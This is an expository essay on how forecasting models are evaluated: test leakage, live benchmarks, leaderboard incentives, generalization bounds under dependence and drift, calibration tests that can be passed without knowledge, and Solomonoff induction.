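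The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question, so it could be included in a test given in 2025. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test date can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed by then. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way and required no forecasting. They propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

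Questions written afterwards from news reports can give away their answers. Newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't, and the details of a question can reveal that something happened. For example, nobody would have thought to ask in advance whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. On one data set of news-based questions, weak classifiers used these clues to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

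Many forecasting systems also search the web, and evaluators restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. But pages can change while keeping their stated date, and search engines sometimes get the date wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo among pages from January to September 2024 and got one that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Even when the dates are correct, the results can reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to the time before the pandemic gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, probably because the search engine's ranking reflects what people found important later. Filtering out pages that reveal an outcome doesn't remove that effect on the ranking of the remaining pages.

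Paleka and colleagues show that a high score on replayed questions has several possible explanations besides skill, and that an outsider usually can't tell which is right. They don't claim to have shown that any published result is wrong, and they say they have no proof that fixing the flaws would lower the scores.

### Questions nobody can answer yet

Live benchmarks use only questions about future events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 1,000 questions, which an automatic process regularly renews. No answer is known when a forecaster submits its probabilities, so neither training data nor a search can reveal it. A public leaderboard shows the scores. Expert forecasters and members of the public also answered a random 200 of the questions, and the experts were more accurate than the best language model. The models tested are now more than two years old, so this result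 is a poor guide to current ones.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, lists Prophet Arena and a series run by the forecasting site Metaculus as two other well-known live benchmarks. It also criticizes live benchmarks for including questions with little practical relevance, such as chess players' ratings and podcast rankings.

ForecastBench takes many of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Paleka and colleagues point out that it scores forecasts on unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast. A system can match that forecast by looking up the market price. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the market price and measuring how much each one improves on it.

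Leaderboards can also reward gambling when only first place counts, even if they use a proper scoring rule, which rewards honesty on average. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster gives 50% to each question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who picks one side and answers as if that side is certain to win gets 0 or 1, for a worse expected score of 0.5. But if two gamblers back different sides, one of them will top the leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, because a gambler is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

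#### Predicting edits to Wikipedia

Gwern's *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes a contest that applies the same idea to text. Contestants would submit frozen models trained on the current Wikipedia. About once a month, the organisers would run every model with the same fixed amount of computation and score how well it predicts the changes made to each article since submission, excluding vandalism and edit wars. The score would cover only the changes because every contestant already has the old text.

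The organisers would also show each contestant the current champion's predictions, piece by piece. A contestant could match the champion by copying it, so the score would measure only what the contestant adds. If the champion uses 1,000,000 bits to encode a month of edits and a contestant uses 990,000, the contestant has saved 10,000 bits. This resembles the proposal to score forecasters on their improvement over the market.

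The design prevents a model from memorising the test, but a contestant could make the edits that its model predicts, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. The proposed filter would catch vandalism but not a sensible correction timed to help the contestant. Scoring only articles with many independent editors would reduce the problem.

### What prospective evaluation costs

The most obvious drawback is the delay. A forecast for next year takes a year to score, and by then the developer has usually replaced the model. Some of the COVID-19 teams also changed their models during the 79 weeks, so their scores measure each team's work over the period rather than any one program. Backtests are still useful for choosing between versions quickly, provided that a live test follows.

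The number of forecasts also overstates the amount of evidence. The COVID-19 baseline's score is an average over 15,460 forecasts, but they come from a few national waves, and models that missed a wave in one state tended to miss it in others. Similarly, one election or pandemic can determine the answers to hundreds of questions on a forecasting site. Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for many places at once.

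The choice of questions can also determine which forecaster scores best. In a sample of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues describe, about half came from a single database of armed conflicts. Suppose half of the questions are about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. Always stating those chances gives an average Brier score of 0.149. A forecaster who learns to predict the rare events perfectly, but still says 50% for the others, lowers the average to 0.125. One who still says 5% for every rare event, but reduces the error on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15, lowers it to 0.099. An evaluator who cares about rare disasters would prefer the first forecaster, so it helps to report scores separately for each kind of question.

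Finally, publishing a forecast can change the outcome, though this isn't a problem for forecasts of rain. Suppose a state will have 1,000 deaths next month without new restrictions and 600 with them, and the governor imposes them whenever the forecast is above 800. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 600 deaths, and a forecast of 600 leads to 1,000. No single-number forecast can be correct, and both of these have an absolute error of 400, even though the first led to 400 fewer deaths. The COVID-19 hub asked teams for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change.

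## What scores on the past can say about the future

Even a forecast registered in advance is scored after the event, so a good prospective record is still a record of the past. A predictor can do perfectly up to any date and then fail at every step. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, shows how to construct such a sequence. After each forecast, the next item is whichever outcome the predictor gave the lower probability, or either one in a tie. For Laplace's rule, with ties going to 0, this produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The rule never gives more than a 50% chance to the next item, so it loses at least 1 bit on every item, although the pattern is obvious. The construction works against any predictor and can start after any number of good scores.

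A past score puts no limit on future loss unless the evaluator assumes some link between past and future. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) calls prediction without such an assumption "hopeless", because the next distribution may have nothing to do with the earlier ones. Exchangeability is a strong assumption that makes the average test loss an unbiased estimate of the next loss, while weaker assumptions give looser guarantees.

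### If the dependence fades

A stationary series is mixing if events far apart in time are nearly independent. In the weather series, where each day matches the day before with probability 0.9, the overall chance of rain is 50%. It is 90% one day after a wet day, 60% a week after, and 50.1% 30 days after. The mixing coefficient β(a) measures how much the past still affects the probabilities a steps ahead. In this series it is 0.4 after one day and less than 0.001 after 30 days.

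*Position* (2026), a paper on time series forecasting, restates a bound that Vitaly Kuznetsov and Mehryar Mohri published in 2014 for series that settle into a stationary distribution. The idea is to look only at every a-th item, so that the items are almost independent. If T = m × a items are available, then with probability at least 1 − δ

long-run expected loss ≤ average past loss + 2 × complexity + M√(ln(a/δ′) / 2m)

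M is the largest possible loss, and δ′ is δ minus a(m − 1)β(a), a correction for the remaining dependence. The complexity term is zero for a single predictor fixed in advance and grows with the flexibility of the family the analyst searched.

Suppose someone tests the forecast "always dry" on 10,000 days of the weather series. With a = 80, each subsequence has 125 nearly independent days, and the bound gives a margin of 17 percentage points at 95% confidence. If all 10,000 days were independent, the margin would be 1.2 points. The bound is very cautious, since 10,000 days of this series estimate the error rate about as precisely as 1,100 independent days, which would give a margin of 3.7 points. But dependence makes the record much less informative than its length suggests, as *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) points out.

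Using the bound requires knowing how fast the dependence fades, which in practice nobody knows exactly. According to *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* (2012), without some condition on that rate, the training error could approach the risk arbitrarily slowly, and there may be no bound at all for a finite record.

The bound also applies to the long-run error rate, which can differ from the chance of an error tomorrow. The "always dry" predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, but if today is wet, it has a 90% chance of being wrong tomorrow.

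### If the series keeps changing

Kuznetsov and Mohri, in *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*, assume neither stationarity nor mixing. They bound the expected loss on the next item, given everything that has happened so far. The evaluator gives the past items weights q₁, …, q_T that add up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the family satisfies

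expected next loss ≤ weighted past loss + discrepancy + M × √(q₁² + … + q_T²) × √(2 ln(N/δ))

For a finite family, N is at most the number of predictors. For an infinite family, N counts the predictors that behave noticeably differently on such data, and the bound has a small extra term. With ten predictors, losses between 0 and 1, and 1,000 equally weighted items, the last term is 0.10 at 95% confidence. Putting all the weight on the latest 100 items raises it to 0.33.

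The discrepancy is the largest amount, over all predictors in the family, by which the expected next loss exceeds the weighted average of the expected past losses. Suppose the family contains two spam filters. Filter A's expected error averaged 10% over the past year and is now 14%, while filter B's averaged 8% and is now 20%. The discrepancy is 12 points, the larger of the two rises. The bound adds these 12 points to the past loss of both filters, since it has to hold whichever one the analyst picks.

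The discrepancy can be zero even though the series isn't stationary. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2018) gives an example in which a walker moves around a circle of numbered positions, stepping back with probability p and forward otherwise. If the walker starts at a known position, the series isn't stationary. But if each predictor guesses some fixed mixture of one step back and one step forward, its expected loss is the same wherever the walker is, so the discrepancy is zero.

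If p depends on the position, equal weights generally leave some discrepancy. The evaluator can remove it by counting only the past steps that started from the walker's current position. If the walker has visited 100 positions equally often, only about one step in a hundred counts. Testing a sales model only on past Decembers is an informal version of this method.

### Estimating the discrepancy

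Nobody has seen the next item, so the data alone can't give the discrepancy. Kuznetsov and Mohri split it into two parts. The first is the gap between the losses on the last s items and the weighted losses on the whole record, which the evaluator can estimate. The second is the gap between the last s items and the next one, which the evaluator can't estimate without an assumption. The most widely used assumption, according to *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023), is a limit on how much the distribution changes at each step.

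Suppose an evaluator has one fixed predictor and 10,000 equally weighted past items, with losses between 0 and 1, and no event's probability changes by more than 0.01 percentage points per item. At 95% confidence, the allowances for the two parts are as follows.

| Recent items used (s) | Noise in the estimated part | Allowance for the unseen part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
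| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Even the best of these windows leaves an allowance of 13 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a filter with a 10% error rate. The bound is more useful for showing what an evaluator has to assume than for calculating a margin.

A better proof could shrink these numbers, but only up to a point. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a 1996 result by Rakesh Barve and Philip Long for independent items whose distribution drifts. In yes-or-no prediction, the unavoidable error is on the order of the cube root of the product of the drift per item and the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. If it is 10 and the drift is 0.0001, the error is about 0.1. Halving that error requires a drift eight times slower. In the earlier example of averaging recent losses, the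 error also grew as the cube root of the drift.

A stronger assumption is that the change will continue in the same direction. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this on neural networks with up to 770 million weights. They trained networks on successive periods of data and tried to predict the weights that would suit a later period, either by averaging past versions or by extending the latest change in the weights. The six tasks included summarising news, sorting academic papers and recognising land use in satellite images. No method consistently beat the latest version of the network, and only slightly shrinking all its weights was consistently no worse. When they extended the latest change, the best step was sometimes negative, which moved the weights back towards their earlier values.

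That is evidence against extrapolating a network's weights, which may not change smoothly even when the data do. In the demand example, a straight line through the sales figures continues the trend perfectly for as long as the trend lasts.

### When rankings survive a change

Defenders of held-out sets can accept all this and still trust them to choose between models. In the replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the old test sets overstated every model's accuracy but ranked the models in mostly the same order as the new ones.

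*Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) analyses a case in which every predictor's expected score shifts by the same amount. The outcome is a fixed linear function of the inputs plus noise, and only the noise variance changes. If it rises from 1 to 3, the expected squared error of one predictor might rise from 1.2 to 3.2 and that of another from 1.5 to 3.5. The past scores are then too low by 2, but the gap between the predictors is still 0.3. In one of the paper's simulations, the noise variance rises from 0.12 to 2.72 over 200 steps. With equal weights, the discrepancy at the end is about 1.7, although the best predictor never changed. Someone who relied on the discrepancy would throw away old data that are still useful for finding that predictor.

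They also show that, in linear regression, the discrepancy overstates the effect of a small change in the best predictor. If a coefficient moves by 0.1 and the input has a variance of 1, keeping the old coefficient adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, while the discrepancy is roughly proportional to 0.1. The discrepancy is therefore often too pessimistic for choosing a model, but it is the right quantity for predicting the loss, because a user will face an error of 3.2 instead of 1.2.

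In time series, the model that scores best on held-out past data may or may not forecast best. In the retail-sales comparison, the three models ranked in the same order on the random split and on the later years. In the epidemic example, the smoother filled in missing days better than the logistic curve with the wrong final size, but its forecast for day 60 was much further off.

Model rankings tend to stay the same when a change makes the cases harder for every model in roughly the same way. A uniform effect like this is plausible for new photos of the same kinds of object, but much less so when the models make similar predictions within the observed range and extrapolate differently beyond it.

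### Regret bounds hold on every sequence

Some guarantees need no assumption about the data, but they limit only a forecaster's regret, which is its extra loss compared with other forecasters on the same sequence. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster mixes the forecasts of a pool of forecasters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that if a member of the pool starts with weight w, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that member's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, on every sequence and at every length. The mixture's probability for a sequence is a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, so it is at least w times that member's probability, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

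The table shows the total loss in bits for an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and the forecaster that assigns probability 0.8 to a repeat.

| Sequence | Laplace | Repeat | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11110000 | 9.30 | 5.25 | 6.17 |
| 10110100 | 9.30 | 13.25 | 10.21 |

The mixture stays within 1 bit of the better forecaster both times, and nobody needs to know beforehand which one will be better. With 1,000 forecasters, the limit is 10 bits in total, or 0.001 bits per item over 10,000 items. The limit also applies to items that nobody has seen yet.

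However, a fair coin would lose only 8 bits on the second sequence, less than the mixture or either member of the pool. Adding the fair coin to the pool lowers the mixture's loss to 9.07 bits, but there will always be sequences on which every member does badly. On those sequences the mixture does badly too, even though the guarantee still holds.

The one-line proof works only if the pool can be listed, so that each member gets a positive weight. Ryabko shows that for some larger sets, every mixture of the members falls behind the best member by a constant amount per item, although some other predictor keeps up with the best member. Ryabko concludes that it is better to assume a set of processes large enough to include the true one, even if predicting them all well is impossible, than to compete with a small set that may be wrong. That is reasonable if such a set exists and is small enough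 to give useful forecasts, but neither is certain for a single economy or climate.

### Can passively collected data validate a model?

In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) makes the stronger claim that testing on held-out data is invalid for much of what modern AI systems do. The main example is a service that recommends books or films. Its data are the ratings users chose to give, so popular items and active users are heavily overrepresented. In Nickel's setting, the goal is to know how well a model predicts every user's opinion of every item, with all user-item pairs counting equally.

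Suppose each film has two traits, action and romance, and each user's rating is the sum of the traits multiplied by that user's taste for each. One user has rated a single film, with one unit of each trait, and gave it 4. The tastes for action and romance add up to 4, but nothing shows how they divide. The user's rating for a pure action film could therefore be any number, even if the traits of every film are known. A world with k traits, in Nickel's terms a matrix of rank k, requires at least k ratings for each user and each item. (The full condition is a little stronger, because those ratings must also connect to users and items that have enough ratings themselves.)

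Most users have few ratings, so the share for whom testing can work falls quickly as the assumed world gets more complex. With parameters that match Book Crossing, a set of book ratings, that share is 100% for rank 8, 59% for rank 10, 11% for rank 20 and 0.2% for rank 100. Collecting more ratings of the same kind raises the share very slowly, because most of them come from users and items that already have many. Nickel also constructed 100 worlds of rank 50 that all fit MovieLens, a set of film ratings, almost perfectly. For half of the unrated pairs, the highest and lowest ratings across these worlds differed by more than 77% of the rating scale.

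The argument depends on several premises, and some are hard to accept for most evaluations:

- **All pairs count equally.** A shop needs to predict opinions of the books it will show, not of every book in the catalogue. Nickel agrees that held-out testing is valid for pairs sampled the way the data were. But a new recommender shows people different books, so its future cases won't come from the old distribution either.
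- **All possible worlds are equally likely.** The main theorem allows ratings of any size and spreads probability evenly over worlds that fit the data. As the range of possible ratings grows, almost all of them are absurdly far from any prediction. This is why the theorem can conclude that the chance of an accurate test is zero for any margin of error. On a scale from 1 to 5, always predicting 3 can't be wrong by more than 2.
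- **Bounded ratings change little.** Nickel only outlines an extension to bounded scales. The MovieLens worlds did respect the scale and still differed widely, but the procedure was designed to push them apart, so they show what the data allow and not what is likely.

The theorem assumes noiseless ratings and does not involve time, but it still shows that data can leave the answer undetermined for cases unlike those collected, whatever the estimator. As Nickel points out, the argument does not apply to a test set drawn at random from the target population, because Hoeffding's inequality then holds for any model. Asking users about randomly chosen films would provide such a test set, but nobody can draw a random sample of next year's cases until next year.

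### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster can pass a calibration check, which compares stated chances with actual frequencies, without knowing anything about the sequence. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that this is possible on any sequence if the forecaster may choose at random and the outcome can't depend on the random choice. A forecaster with a fixed rule can fail badly, for example if it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise.

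A forecaster can divide the probabilities into ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and record how often it rained on the days when the forecast fell in each band.

1. If some band is unused, or its rain frequency lies inside it, the forecaster picks a forecast from that band.
2. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring bands where it has rained too often for the lower one and too rarely for the upper one. Such a pair must exist, because the bottom band can only have had too much rain and the top band too little.
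3. It tosses a weighted coin to choose between the two.

Rain makes the record worse if the coin picked the lower band and better if it picked the upper one, and a dry day does the opposite. If the coin is weighted correctly, these effects cancel on average whatever the weather does, so the errors grow much more slowly than the number of days.

Other tests have the same weakness. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) describes judging an expert by his forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose the test ends after a fixed number of days and has at least a 95% chance of passing an expert who knows the true process. Then an expert who knows nothing about the process has a randomized forecasting strategy that passes almost as often, whatever the process is.

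The proof treats the test as a game in which nature picks a process and Bob picks a theory. If nature picks at random, the resulting mixture is itself a process, and Bob could pass by reporting it if he knew it. The minimax theorem then implies that Bob can pick his theory at random in a way that does almost as well against every process. Eran Shmaya showed in 2008 that the result also holds for tests that never end.

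Now suppose Alice knows the process is exchangeable and requires Bob's theory to be exchangeable too. If the data are finite, Bob can still pass without knowing anything. If the data are infinite, Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that he can't cheat. By de Finetti's theorem, Bob's theory amounts to a distribution over the bias of a coin. Alice can learn the actual bias from the infinite sequence and Bob's exact distribution from his infinitely many forecasts, then compare the two.

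The simplest version allows only theories with a single fixed bias. Bob passes if he states the same probability every day and it equals the long-run frequency of heads. An expert who knows that the bias is 0.37 will pass. Someone who doesn't know the bias would have to guess the exact number, and for nearly every bias the chance of guessing it is zero.

Assuming exchangeability makes a meaningful test possible again, but that test never finishes. Alice could instead ask Bob what he would have forecast after events that didn't happen. Tests that use these answers can catch an ignorant expert without assuming anything about the process, but they violate Dawid's prequential principle.

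Despite these results, comparing forecasters' scores still separates skill from ignorance on the observed sequence. The results concern a pass-or-fail verdict on one expert, and the minimax argument gives no method for finding Bob's strategy. In the weather series, a forecaster who says 50% every day and one who knows how often the weather repeats are both calibrated, but the first loses 1 bit per day and the second loses 0.47 bits.

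### Does a short code mean good predictions?

Compression seems to offer a way to avoid assumptions. A short code means that a predictor has done well so far. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed mixing all computer programs that could generate the data, weighting each L-bit program by about 2⁻ᴸ. By the regret bound, this mixture loses at most about L bits more than any forecaster that an L-bit program can describe. If a simple rule generates the data, the mixture will soon predict almost as well as the rule itself.

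The weights also address the problem of two processes that agree until 31 December. If the program for the one that changes in January is 20 bits longer, because it has to specify the date and the change, that process gets about a millionth of the other's weight. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook's claim that this approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, and a 2024 paper's claim that it "arguably solved" the problem.

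One of Sterkenburg's reasons for doubting this is that no computer can run the method. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, and his proof uses the same trick as Ryabko's. If a program can calculate the predictor's forecasts, another program can always output the item the predictor rates less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor fails on it. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, and any version that stops after a finite time loses the guarantee.

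Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so two languages can give completely different results for any particular sequence. In a language designed for the purpose, the process that changes in January could have the shorter program.

The regret bound also holds without giving short programs more weight, as long as every program has some. Sterkenburg therefore argues that the mixture succeeds because it includes so many predictors, and that it's unclear what a preference for simplicity adds. The weights do affect how many bits the mixture loses before it concentrates on the right program, which matters a great deal on a short record. But a weighting that saves bits on one kind of sequence loses them on another, so choosing it means assuming something about the data.

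Sterkenburg accepts that such an assumption may suit real data. He discusses work from 2025 in which neural networks with random weights tended to compute functions that were simple, as measured by a standard compression algorithm. If real data are usually simple in that sense, this tendency would help explain why trained networks predict well. He calls it a starting point, because someone still has to work out which data a preference for simple functions suits.

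Code length still works for comparing predictors on a given sequence, where it is just their total loss. But the predictor with the shorter code may not do better on later data, so that needs a separate check. On ImageNet, for example, the network with the longest code was not the worst after ordinary training.
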